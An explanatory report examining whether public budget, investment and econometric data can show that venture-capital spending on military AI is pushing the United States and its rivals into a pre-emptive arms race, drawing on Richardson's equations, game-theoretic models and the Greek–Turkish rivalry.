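# Can public data show whether AI investment is driving a pre-emptive arms race?

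## What is an arms race, and what is ordinary defence spending?

An arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons in peacetime, in which two rival states each arm at least partly because the other does. The best-known cases are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Politicians, journalists and researchers have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade. Some writers now make the more specific claim that investment in military AI, much of it venture capital (private investment in young and risky companies), frightens rival governments into arming before anyone has built the weapon they fear. Testing that claim against public data means separating spending prompted by that fear from spending governments would have done anyway.

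### Arms races, build-ups and other races

The usual starting point is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's definition of an arms race in *Arms Races* (1958): a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. This excludes single large purchases, wartime production and worldwide rises in arms. Huntington thought the idea of a "general" arms race was a fallacy, because when many powers arm at once, they either are not reacting to one another or are engaged in several separate two-sided rivalries. A rise in world spending on military AI therefore cannot establish a race. That requires evidence that two particular rivals, most obviously the United States and China, are reacting to each other.

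Huntington's example of growth without a race is the US Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without regard to any other fleet. The difference is whether a state sets its goals relative to a rival's forces or by its own needs. Britain set the number of its largest warships relative to rival navies, but set the number of its cruisers by what it thought the empire needed. If every state set absolute goals, as Britain did for cruisers, no race could begin. Huntington also suspected that governments often state an absolute need to hide a relative ambition, which would make official documents less reliable as evidence of their goals.

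When two rivals' forces grow together and nobody has established why, "mutual military build-up" is a more careful term than "arms race". Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who studied Greece and Turkey from 1828 onwards, reserve "arms race" for build-ups known to be driven by competitive motives, and they argue that the motive cannot be established from statistics alone. In one of their cases, it is clear from the historical record. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire contracted for two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, and because the Ottoman ships would arrive first, the Greek prime minister also began to explore a preventive war. Greece was reacting to the contracts, before the Ottoman navy had either ship, although everyone already knew what a dreadnought could do.

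Even when states are known rivals, it can be hard to tell whether they are in an arms race. *From the Archive* (2021), a strategist's essay, describes identifying arms races as an unsolved theoretical problem, because states that think they may fight each other will normally try to keep a favourable military balance whether or not they are racing.

AI adds two further kinds of competition that are easy to confuse with an arms race. One is competition over technology. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, as a general-purpose technology that armies use but whose larger effect on national power may come through the civilian economy. Scharre accepted that countries may be racing to adopt AI but denied that this was an arms race, partly because military AI took up so little of the defence budget. The estimate Scharre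 cited, $5 billion or about 0.7 per cent of US defence spending in fiscal 2020, predates the much larger requests of 2026. The budget argument therefore needs newer figures, though the argument that AI is a general-purpose technology does not depend on them.

Scharre relied on a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending and excludes growth caused by domestic forces outside the rivalry. Hardly any real budget would meet the second condition if it were applied strictly. Evidence might support a looser condition, that one side increases its spending "at least partly because the other does."

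Companies also compete with each other for customers. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a contest driven by profit, in which revenue and market share are the best measures of success and the leading firms do not build weapons. But much of what these firms make is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so a foreign defence ministry that sees billions invested in chips or AI models cannot easily tell whether the money is for commercial or military competition.

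Fear can drive an arms race even when neither side wants to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British believed it was directed at them. Jervis agreed that Germany intended to use the fleet against Britain, but argued that the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to the British navy.

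### What drives military budgets without a race

Countries spend a great deal on ordinary defence, meaning military spending that can be explained by existing threats, wars, the need to replace equipment, alliance commitments, national income and domestic politics, without any reaction to a rival's AI investment.

War is the most obvious cause of higher defence spending. In April 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending*, that the Pentagon wanted more money for the kinds of drones and air defences it had used in the war with Iran. In June the White House asked Congress for a further $87.6 billion, much of it for the same war. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that over $17 billion of that would go to operations, training,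 replacing equipment lost or damaged in combat and other mission costs. The request also included money for drones and advanced computing. A tally of spending on "autonomous systems" could therefore have risen in 2026 even if rivals' start-ups had played no part in US decisions.

Equipment ages in peacetime too, and armed forces replace it on schedules that may have little to do with a rival's latest move. Economic growth and alliance targets can also raise spending. A government that always spends 3 per cent of national income on defence will spend more each year that the economy grows. President Trump has called on NATO members to spend 5 per cent, and an ally that went from 2 per cent to 5 would spend two and a half times as much if its national income stayed the same. Such a target may well reflect fear of Russia, but it need not reflect fear of Russian venture capital investment in AI.

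Habit also affects defence spending. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to review how the Pentagon plans and spends its money, found that the armed services and defence agencies typically draft their budgets before senior officials have finished the strategy documents that should guide them. Lobbying, like habit, favours keeping and enlarging what already exists. Huntington noted that a state may also buy arms to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

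To separate an arms race from ordinary defence spending, Nioutsikos and colleagues estimate a "subsistence" level of spending for each period of a rivalry and look only at growth above it. This is a sensible first step, but it doesn't distinguish a pre-emptive arms race from a traditional one. A state that buys interceptors because its rival has deployed missiles is responding to an existing threat. If the rival responds in turn, the two may be in a traditional arms race, and AI investment may have had nothing to do with it.

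### How money reaches a weapon

Public data on military AI come from several stages between investment and a finished weapon, and the figures at each stage measure different things. The table follows these stages in the US, where they are unusually visible to the public.

| Stage | What happens | Usual timing | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding | Investors buy shares in a company, which starts developing a product | Often years before any government order | Announcements by companies and investors; commercial databases |
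| Request | The Pentagon plans its budget and the president sends it to Congress | Planning starts about two years before Congress approves the money | Budget books with lines for individual programmes |
| Appropriation | Congress grants the money by law | Due by 1 October, usually late | Bills, committee reports and the final act |
| Contract | A military office signs an agreement with a firm | Often months after the appropriation | Announcements, which may give only the contract ceiling, the most the deal could ever pay |
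| Obligation | The government legally commits a sum | At signature and with each later order | Federal award records |
| Outlay | The government pays | Months or years after the obligation | Totals by account, seldom by product |

Work on a US defence budget starts about two years before Congress approves the funds, according to Breaking Defense, and more than two years before the Pentagon spends any money, according to Federal News Network. If a foreign funding round alarmed American planners in the spring of 2026, the regular budget request published that spring would be a poor place to look for the effect, because most of the work on it was already done. Congress can act faster by passing a supplemental appropriation for unforeseen needs or by using reconciliation, a separate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

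Congress may also approve much less than the Pentagon requests. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, of which $350 billion was to come through reconciliation. That portion included about $103 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy", which covers AI, low-cost autonomous systems and defences against drones. CSIS reported that by late summer the House had passed a budget plan with $60 billion in reconciliation money for all of defence, and the Senate had postponed its vote. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans announced in *Defense, 2027* that their bill would move nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into regular annual funding. Citing the $103 billion in the spring as American spending on autonomy would have been a mistake, because Congress had not approved it.

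The Pentagon has been operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds funding at the previous year's level, in this case until 11 December. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, puts the money available at $838.5 billion, 44 per cent below the request, and reports that this is the 38th time in 50 years that the department has begun a fiscal year on temporary funding. Under such a law the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception, so flat spending in the autumn is little evidence of what planners want.

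Reconciliation money distorts comparisons between years as well. Congress granted about $157 billion for defence this way in 2025, and the Pentagon can commit the money at any time up to fiscal 2029. The Congressional Budget Office, in *DoD's 2026 Budget Request* (2026), concluded that some of it was replacing regular funding rather than adding to it. Hadley reports that the Air Force paid for almost all its 2026 purchases of the F-15EX fighter out of reconciliation money, so the stopgap left the programme with $115 million, against a request of $2.65 billion. Someone who looked only at the regular accounts would wrongly conclude that the programme was close to ending.

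The last two stages take years. *Shifting Funding*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that long-standing policy requires the Pentagon to obtain the full price of a weapon in the year it buys it, although the department has made exceptions for ships, aircraft and satellites. The appropriation therefore rises all at once, while the payments are spread over time. Outlays are the strongest evidence that money was spent, but they appear last, so they are better for testing whether a build-up happened than for testing what caused it.

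AI spending is hard to find even in the detailed budget books. The Commission on PPBE Reform points out that the accounts follow the phases of industrial production (research, then procurement, then operation), whereas decision-makers think mainly in terms of capabilities, so funding for a single programme may be split across several accounts. The research account is the obvious place to look for spending on something that does not yet exist, but it is very large. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, puts the fiscal 2027 request for research, development and testing at $343.7 billion, including the reconciliation portion.

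### Four explanations for a rising budget

Suppose that two rivals both spend more on military AI. Four explanations compete:

1. Each government is reacting to a capability that it infers from the other's investment. This is pre-emptive pressure, that is, pressure to spend now because a rival's money suggests a weapon that does not yet exist. When the inference rests on market expectations, valuations or company claims, and the rival has demonstrated nothing, the pressure is speculative.
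2. Governments are responding to demonstrated threats. Here the spending is a strategic necessity, which the military need would justify whatever investors believed.
3. A common shock, such as a war or a technical advance, has moved both budgets at once, and neither government is reacting to the other.
4. The push is domestic. Politicians want jobs or a reputation for toughness, firms want contracts, and investors with capital to place want a customer for the companies they have funded.

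The first has some historical support. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra dreadnoughts because it suspected Germany was secretly building more than it had announced, and in 1956 Congress, influenced by exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production, gave the Air Force an additional $900 million. Huntington recounts both as cases of governments arming against forces that later proved smaller than feared. But the British and the Americans had miscounted weapons of a familiar kind, and alarm at a weapon that nobody has built would go further than that.

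The domestic explanation is hard to separate from the first, because people who want more spending often point to a rival. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and cited China's plans and resources as grounds for concern. Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes the commission as heavy with industry insiders. The commissioners may have been right about China and may also have stood to gain from saying so. Huntington observed decades earlier that politicians, agencies and private groups tend to believe the estimates of enemy strength that support policies they already want.

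All four explanations can be partly true of the same budget. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justified its recommendation by naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in the same passage cited technological change in warfare, the lessons of military operations in 2026 and low stocks of munitions. One cause can also strengthen another. For example, a war may show that cheap drones work, investors then put money into drone makers, and planners in a third country take that investment as a sign of what they will face.

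## How could AI investment push a rival to arm before any weapon exists?

For a start-up's funding round in one country to raise military spending in another, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Investors fund a system that nobody has shown to work.
2. The firm announces the system, or the money it has raised for it.
3. A rival government notices and believes that the weapon may be coming.
4. That government spends earlier, or spends more, than it had planned.
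5. Its spending raises the value of the original firm, which can then raise more money and start the cycle again.

Spencer Clark, a staff writer at the McGill Journal of Political Science, a student journal, makes this argument most directly. He writes that venture capital now creates security dilemmas "through speculation before real capabilities exist". Three other works cover parts of the argument more fully. Schwarz, in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), examines how venture capital has changed the American military. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, considers how defence money may spread AI development to more countries. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, warns in *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* of a build-up in which budgets, investors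 and start-ups reinforce one another.

| Step | Clark | Schwarz | Bego | Project Ploughshares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors fund an unproven system | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| The firm announces it | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | General remarks |
| A rival government believes it | Assumed | Not studied | Indirect evidence | Not studied |
| The rival spends earlier or more | Assumed | Not studied | Evidence of spending for other reasons | Not studied |
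| The firm's value rises | Assumed | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Assumed |

### Where the evidence runs out

Investors have good reasons to fund weapons that may never work. Schwarz explains that a venture fund usually has about ten years to return money to its backers, and that most of the companies it invests in fail or do only moderately well. About 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns, so investors look for the few firms that might grow fifty- or a hundredfold. Start-ups raise money every 12 to 18 months and need a higher valuation each time, so they have a motive to announce ambitious plans early.

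Clark's example is the X-BAT, an AI-piloted fighter jet that the American firm Shield AI unveiled after 18 months of development. In theory it can take off without a runway. It had not flown when Clark wrote, and Shield AI did not expect to deploy it before 2028. But Clark notes that the firm won a Coast Guard contract worth about $200 million in 2024 for a different drone, which is now in use.

Announced AI spending can be as uncertain as an announced weapon, and a foreign planner who budgets against the full amount is relying on a promise. At the start of President Trump's current term, OpenAI and its partners promised to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure through Project Stargate, which they presented as a way to keep the United States ahead. By April 2026, Bego described the commitment as apparently dormant.

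None of the four works identifies a government that armed because of a funding round or company announcement in a rival country. Clark's main example of a government reaction is Replicator, a Pentagon drive to buy thousands of drones, but he presents it as a response to the growth of China's armed forces, which American intelligence can observe. Clark also mentions the drones that China paraded in 2025 and predictions that it will invade Taiwan in 2027. Any of these could explain American spending even if Chinese investors had no influence on it.

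Bego comes closest to showing a government inferring military capability from commercial activity. China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion" expects private companies to help modernise its armed forces, and policymakers in Washington have concluded that practically all Chinese technology could have a military use. They responded with export controls on advanced chips rather than by buying weapons. Governments that worry about a rival's technology can try to slow the rival down, which would not appear in a defence budget. Bego also describes governments spending heavily on their own AI and chips, but mostly because another country had cut off their supplies or might do so.

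In Schwarz's account, the alarm about China comes largely from American companies and their investors. A co-founder of Shield AI wrote that "China is Netflix, the US military is Blockbuster". The National Security Commission on AI mentioned China 604 times in its 2021 report. Venture firms employ more than 50 former Pentagon officials, and one firm, Andreessen Horowitz, spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023. This is good evidence that investors invoke a rival to influence their own government, but it does not show that Chinese venture capital alarmed anyone in Washington. Schwarz writes about the American market and does not examine how Beijing interprets American investment.

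The idea that the rival's spending makes the original firm more valuable also has a gap. If China spends more because of an American start-up, none of that money goes to the start-up. Its value rises only if Washington responds by buying more, or if investors expect it to. Security fears can raise a company's value. Bego reports that shares in Eutelsat, a European satellite company, surged in 2025 when European governments began to worry about relying on its American competitor, Starlink. In that case, though, the governments feared dependence on an ally. The cycle of rising budgets, venture capital and new start-ups that Project Ploughshares describes could run inside a single country.

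### When is an unproven threat worth arming against?

Even without a documented case, we can ask whether a sensible government would react this way. Suppose a rival is developing a weapon that might work. If it works and the government has no defence, the government loses 100, in whatever units it uses to compare harm with money. A programme that costs 10 would prevent the whole loss.

At first the government thinks the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of working. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 5 per cent of 100, or 5, which is less than the programme costs, so it does nothing. Then the rival's start-up raises a large sum, and the government revises its estimate to 15 per cent. The expected loss is now 15, which is more than the programme costs, so the programme is worth funding even though the weapon will probably still fail.

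The government starts arming when its estimate passes 10 per cent. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the government would have started before the funding round. A round can therefore change a government's decision only if that government was already fairly close to acting. Where the feared loss is enormous, a government may arm on the slightest suspicion, and investment makes no difference.

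### How much should a funding round change the estimate?

A jump from 5 to 15 per cent is reasonable only if funding rounds are a good guide to which weapons will work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how good a guide they must be. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the round = odds before the round × (chance of the round if the weapon is real ÷ chance of the round if it is not)*

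To raise the government's estimate from 5 to 15 per cent, the funding round must be about 3.4 times as likely if the weapon is real as if it is a dud. This is the ratio between odds of 15:85 (about 0.176) and 5:95 (about 0.053). If 60 per cent of firms with a real weapon raise a round like this, no more than about 18 per cent of firms with a dud can do so. A ratio of about 2.1 would be enough to bring the government to the 10 per cent at which it starts the programme.

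If investors are as likely to fund weapons that will fail as weapons that will work, the ratio is 1, and the government should keep its estimate at 5 per cent. The ratio covers both ways a funding round could matter. Investors may know something about the weapon, and their money may pay for the engineering that makes it work. In either case, weapons that work will have attracted more funding than weapons that fail.

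Schwarz's description of the industry suggests a fairly low ratio. Investors buy a stake because they expect the company's valuation to rise, and they may sell at a profit before anyone learns whether its product would win a war. But an investor can often inspect test results and accounts that a foreign analyst never sees, and a firm with equipment already in service is a better investment than one with only a video. None of the four works estimates the ratio, although the argument for speculative pressure depends heavily on it.

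Governments can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a funding round is twice as likely if the weapon is real as if it is not, and a newspaper then reports the firm's new valuation. An analyst who treats the report as separate evidence of equal strength will raise the estimated probability that the weapon is real from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent and recommend the programme. But the funding round set the valuation, so the correct estimate is about 9.5 per cent, just too low to justify starting the programme.

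### Why start early, and why wait?

The main reason to start early is that defences take a long time to build. If the rival needs three years to field its weapon and the defence takes five, a government that starts today will be exposed for two years, while one that waits until the weapon is in service will be exposed for five. Budgeting adds to the delay. If a country takes about two years to prepare a budget, as the United States does, and ignores the X-BAT until 2028, it would have no funds for a response before 2030.

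But the worked example left out the option of waiting for better information. Suppose a test next year will show for certain whether the rival's weapon works, and the government could still get its defence ready in time if it began then. The government would pay for the programme only if the test succeeded, which has a 15 per cent chance, so the average cost would be 1.5 instead of 10. Waiting would be much the better choice, even after the alarming funding round.

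In this example, starting now is the better choice only if a late start would leave the government exposed to more than about 57 per cent of the loss. The case for arming early therefore depends on both a believable threat and a defence that the government could not build quickly later. A new class of aircraft or submarine meets the second condition much better than software that an army can buy and adapt in months.

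Waiting has other advantages. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that militaries never really know what will work until they fight a war. A government that starts too soon may build a defence against the wrong thing. Bego argues that there is also an economic second-mover advantage, because if the AI boom collapses, countries that held back will have wasted less and may be able to buy computing power cheaply. A government can also pay for a small research project now, so that a full programme would take less time if it became necessary.

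### Models of arming under uncertainty

The rival's behaviour was fixed in these calculations. Economists and political scientists have also modelled what happens when each side tries to guess what the other will do.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe two governments that must decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both score zero. A government that builds pays a cost, *c*. If it alone builds, it also gains a small advantage, *μ*, and a government that is caught without the weapon loses a larger amount, *d*. Each knows its own cost, which may be political or moral as well as financial, but not its rival's. A government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* will build too if

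*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Suppose a government loses 100 if only its rival builds and gains 1 if only it builds, and the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80. Only governments with costs below 1 would build regardless of the rival, and the chance of facing one is 1.25 per cent. Because of that chance, a government with a cost of up to about 2.2 would build as a precaution. Its rival can work this out, so governments with costs of up to 3.8 build as well, then those with costs of up to 5.7, and so on until governments at every cost level build. Both sides end up armed, although both would have been better off if neither had built.

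Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less. They call this inequality the multiplier condition. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the spiral can stop partway. The spiral also cannot start if one side's preferences are public knowledge.

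The model shows that suspicion alone can produce an arms race between rational governments. In the model, each government is unsure whether its rival wants to build the weapon, but both already know what the weapon is worth. The model therefore supports an explanation based on fear of hidden intentions better than one based on fear of unproven technology. A funding round could still matter if it suggested that private money had made arming cheaper for the rival. Where the multiplier condition already holds, however, both governments will arm with or without the funding round.

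Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even if nobody can enforce a promise, provided that governments determined to arm are rare enough. Talking works because different kinds of government send different messages. Those moderately inclined to arm say so, because they care most about matching whatever the rival does, while peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones both claim to be peaceful. If every government sent the same message, it would reveal nothing about the sender. Company announcements reveal little for a similar reason, since a firm gains from promising a revolutionary weapon whether or not it can build one.

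Both governments in that model decide once and simultaneously, so it cannot explain why one of them would move early. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) deals with development over time and gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons. A prospect like that gives a rival reason to care about a project long before it works, although this project was funded by a government and not by investors.

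Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, argues that countries in a race spend more on development when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, but both tend to spend more when the laggard catches up. If this is right, the effect of AI investment depends on which side receives it. Investment that brings a Chinese firm level with its American competitors should lead both governments to spend more. But if the investment takes an American firm further ahead, it should, if anything, reduce the pressure on both governments, contrary to what Clark's argument would suggest.

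### Objections

One objection is that intelligence services know companies exaggerate and will discount their claims. They can sometimes check those claims against other evidence. Bego cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western firms on the battlefield, and foreign analysts can read the same reports. If analysts correct perfectly for exaggeration, a press release doesn't change their estimates and so can't push a rival to arm.

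As Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez, a government can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but it has no easy way to tell whose software is better. It may be tempted to judge by investment instead. Incentives within intelligence services can also mislead a government. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its agents on the information they brought in, Scharre said, so they filled the system with worthless reports. An agency that rewards warnings about foreign AI could end up with worthless reports too.

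Another objection is that investors follow government demand rather than create it. Bego attributes the growth in investor interest largely to the promise of high defence spending and to AI's usefulness in war, especially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A rival could have read about that spending in published budgets, and would then learn little from a funding round.

Influence between governments and companies runs in both directions. Schwarz recounts that Palantir, a venture-backed data analysis company, sued the US Army in 2016 for shutting it out of a competition, won the case and later secured the $823 million contract. Investors may also pay for a prototype before any government has ordered one, in which case their choice of projects could be informative. Still, if investors are mostly pursuing contracts that governments have already promised, most of the alarm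 their investment causes abroad is a reaction to those governments. Only the rest of the investment would count as speculative pressure, and it could be much smaller than the headline figures.

Scharre objects that countries are competing over adoption, not spending. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and argued that getting a technology first, or even having the best version of it, matters less than working out how to use it. Armies had to learn how to use tanks, for example. On this view, a rival's spending is a poor guide to its future strength, and matching that spending would be a poor response.

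The 1 per cent figure predates the Pentagon's spring 2026 request, in which about 7 per cent of the total was for new technology and autonomy, a category broader than AI. Scharre's point about learning to use the technology still gives good reason to doubt that extra spending buys an equal amount of military power. But governments can feel pressure to adopt AI quickly as well as to spend more on it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warned that even the perception of a race could lead countries to cut corners on testing. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a similar choice, in which states racing to introduce a dangerous military technology must trade its safety against their performance in the race. A frightened government might field a system a year early and test it less, without spending more in total.

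## How have scholars tested for arms races, and do the tests work for AI?

Researchers have looked for arms races in military spending figures since the early twentieth century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations during the First World War. Most later studies either estimate some version of his equations or apply simpler rules about how fast two military budgets must grow to count as an arms race. Both approaches usually rely on total military spending, of which AI is still a small part.

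### Richardson's equations

Richardson's model describes how fast each of two rivals, A and B, adds to its arms. If *x* is A's level of arms and *y* is B's, then

*rate of change of x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*rate of change of y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* is A's reaction to its rival. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. The term *ax* has a minus sign because it stands for fatigue, the way A's existing military burden slows further growth. The constant *g* is what Richardson called grievance, a standing hostility or ambition that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons. B's equation has the same three parts.

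If *ab* is larger than *kl*, fatigue outweighs reaction and both countries approach a fixed level of arms. If *kl* is larger, each side's increases prompt further increases by the other, and the build-up grows without limit. The table shows two identical countries that each start with military spending of 20 a year. Fatigue (*a* and *b*) is 0.5 and grievance (*g* and *h*) is 10 in every row, so the rows differ only in how strongly the countries react to each other.

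| Reaction (*k* and *l*) | Spending after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | Stays at 20 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 47 | Settles at 50 |
| 0.6 | 93 | 211 | Grows without limit |

With a reaction of 0.3, each country's spending levels off at 50 a year, 30 of it due to the rivalry. A researcher who looks only for rising budgets would then miss the rivalry, even though it has more than doubled each country's spending.

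The model has no separate term for pre-emptive pressure. A reacts to *y*, the arms that B already has, and investment in a start-up in country B adds nothing to *y* until B buys a weapon. If A's government arms because of that investment, the extra spending goes into *g*, together with historical grudges and domestic politics. An economist would then see A's spending rise without any reaction to B's arms, and would normally count that as evidence against an arms race.

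### What economists found when they estimated the model

Economists test the model by converting it into an equation for yearly data and checking whether B's past spending helps predict A's, after allowing for A's own past spending and other influences such as national income. In *The econometrics of arms races*, Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000) survey the difficulties, which include identification, expectations and the stability of the estimates over time.

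It is hard to identify an arms race from spending figures because different causes can produce the same figures. Richardson tested his model on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that two countries' spending could grow exponentially because each has a powerful arms industry at home, or because both are responding to a third country. Some scholars doubt that states react to each other much. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who thought domestic forces drove national arms policy and called the action-reaction idea "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

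A country that reacts to a rival's expected spending can appear to have moved first. Suppose B announces in 2026 that it will buy a new fleet in 2030, and A responds by expanding its own fleet in 2027. A's spending rises three years before B's. An economist who assumes that reactions come after the spending that provoked them would conclude that B was reacting to A, or that neither was reacting to the other. This reversal might happen occasionally in an ordinary arms race, but it would happen every time governments arm against weapons that do not exist yet.

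The strength of a reaction can also change. Estimates for India and Pakistan suggested a fairly stable relationship between their military budgets from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down around the time both countries went nuclear. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that such relationships are unlikely to stay constant, and that researchers cannot study two countries without considering the wider strategic setting. In Richardson's model, for example, three countries can have a runaway build-up even if any two of them alone would not.

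New technology may undermine Richardson's model in a more basic way. Smith describes an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that the model assumes constant or declining returns, meaning that doubling an effort at most doubles the result. Some new military technologies may give increasing returns. Software is a plausible example, because it is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Richardson's equations allow only one level of arms at which two rivals settle, but with increasing returns the same rivals could settle at either a high or a low level, depending on where they started. An arms control agreement might then move them from the high level to the low one.

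Even with good data, economists have to make many choices that affect the answer. They can measure arms by spending, spending as a share of national income, or numbers of weapons, and their estimates may change with the exchange rate they use to compare two budgets. Richardson's model gives little guidance on these choices, so Smith warns that a researcher can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed. Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence for stable reactions of Richardson's type in data on military spending over time.

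### Greece and Turkey

If these methods work anywhere, they should work for Greece and Turkey. Both belong to NATO, but they fell into conflict over Cyprus in 1974 and have come close to war several times since. In 1985 Greece officially named Turkey as a principal threat to its security.

The findings are nevertheless split. *The Greek-Turkish rivalry* (Karamanis and Kechrinioti, 2023) reviews 15 earlier studies, of which six find an arms race, six find none and three find partial evidence. The studies cover different periods and use different methods. They also disagree about which country responds to the other and when any race took place. In 2002 the economist Nadir Öcal found that changes in Turkish spending affected Greek spending. In 2009, using another model, Öcal and a co-author found that Turkish spending adjusted to the long-run balance between the two countries, while Greek spending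 did not. One review suggests that any race ended in the second half of the 1980s, but a later study finds one from 2000 to 2014.

Karamanis and Kechrinioti then ran their own test on yearly data from 1960 to 2020, using four measures of each country's build-up. They predicted each country's spending from the past spending of both, and found that a sudden rise in one had no effect on the other. But their model starts from the assumption that a rival's past spending has no influence, and gives that assumption considerable weight. This is a standard way to get usable estimates from a short series, and they also tried other weights, but it makes a weak reaction harder to detect.

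Other economists have looked for different kinds of reaction. In *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found some long-run relationship between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind Richardson's model predicts. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000) treated the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses high or low military spending. According to Karamanis and Kechrinioti, the data were consistent with each country choosing independently.

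Military budgets can also rise together without an arms race. Nioutsikos and colleagues found joint build-ups by Greece and Turkey between 1930 and 1956, when the two countries had no military disputes with each other. They attribute the build-ups first to the crisis that led to the Second World War and then to the early Cold War.

The split results make it hard to conclude much from a negative finding about AI. Greece had publicly named its rival, and economists had decades of figures for both countries, yet several of them found no reaction. Greek governments may have been going to spend the money anyway, or the tests may be too weak to detect a reaction. Military AI has been a significant budget item for about a decade at most, so a similar test on the United States and China would be weaker still.

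### Growth thresholds

Political scientists who study how disputes turn into wars use a simpler test. They check whether both rivals' military spending grew unusually fast, without estimating how each reacted to the other. Under the rule Paul Diehl proposed in 1983, two states are in a joint build-up if both increase their military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before a dispute.

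Michael Horn's 1987 measure compares each country's spending growth before the dispute with that country's average over the whole study period, which for Horn was 1816 to 1980, rather than with a fixed rate. Growth before the dispute must be above that average, and it must be faster in the second half of the pre-dispute years than in the first. Two countries whose budgets grow by a steady 10 per cent a year would meet Diehl's rule but fail Horn's, because their growth is not speeding up. Horn's measure could count two countries whose budgets grew by 3 per cent a year for a few years and then by 6 per cent, which is too slow for Diehl's rule.

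These measures are useful for studying war. Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) applied both and found that, with either one, disputes were more likely to become wars after a joint build-up. In one comparison using Diehl's rule, 14 of 53 disputes that followed a joint build-up led to war, compared with 17 of 204 other disputes. These results do not show why the countries were arming, or even that the build-ups themselves made war more likely. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Diehl and Mark Crescenzi called for better theory and for tests of whether the link between build-ups and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

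The United States and China do not meet Diehl's rule. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), US military spending was 11 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2016 after inflation, and China's was 62 per cent higher. Those increases average about 1.2 per cent a year for the United States and 5.5 per cent for China. China's largest annual increase of the decade was 7.4 per cent, in 2025, so its growth cannot have averaged 8 per cent over any three of those years.

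In 2025, China's military spending rose to an estimated $336 billion, while US military spending fell by 7.5 per cent to $954 billion. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and the US total fell mainly because there was no new emergency funding for Ukraine. The US continued to invest in nuclear and advanced conventional weapons, partly to deter China.

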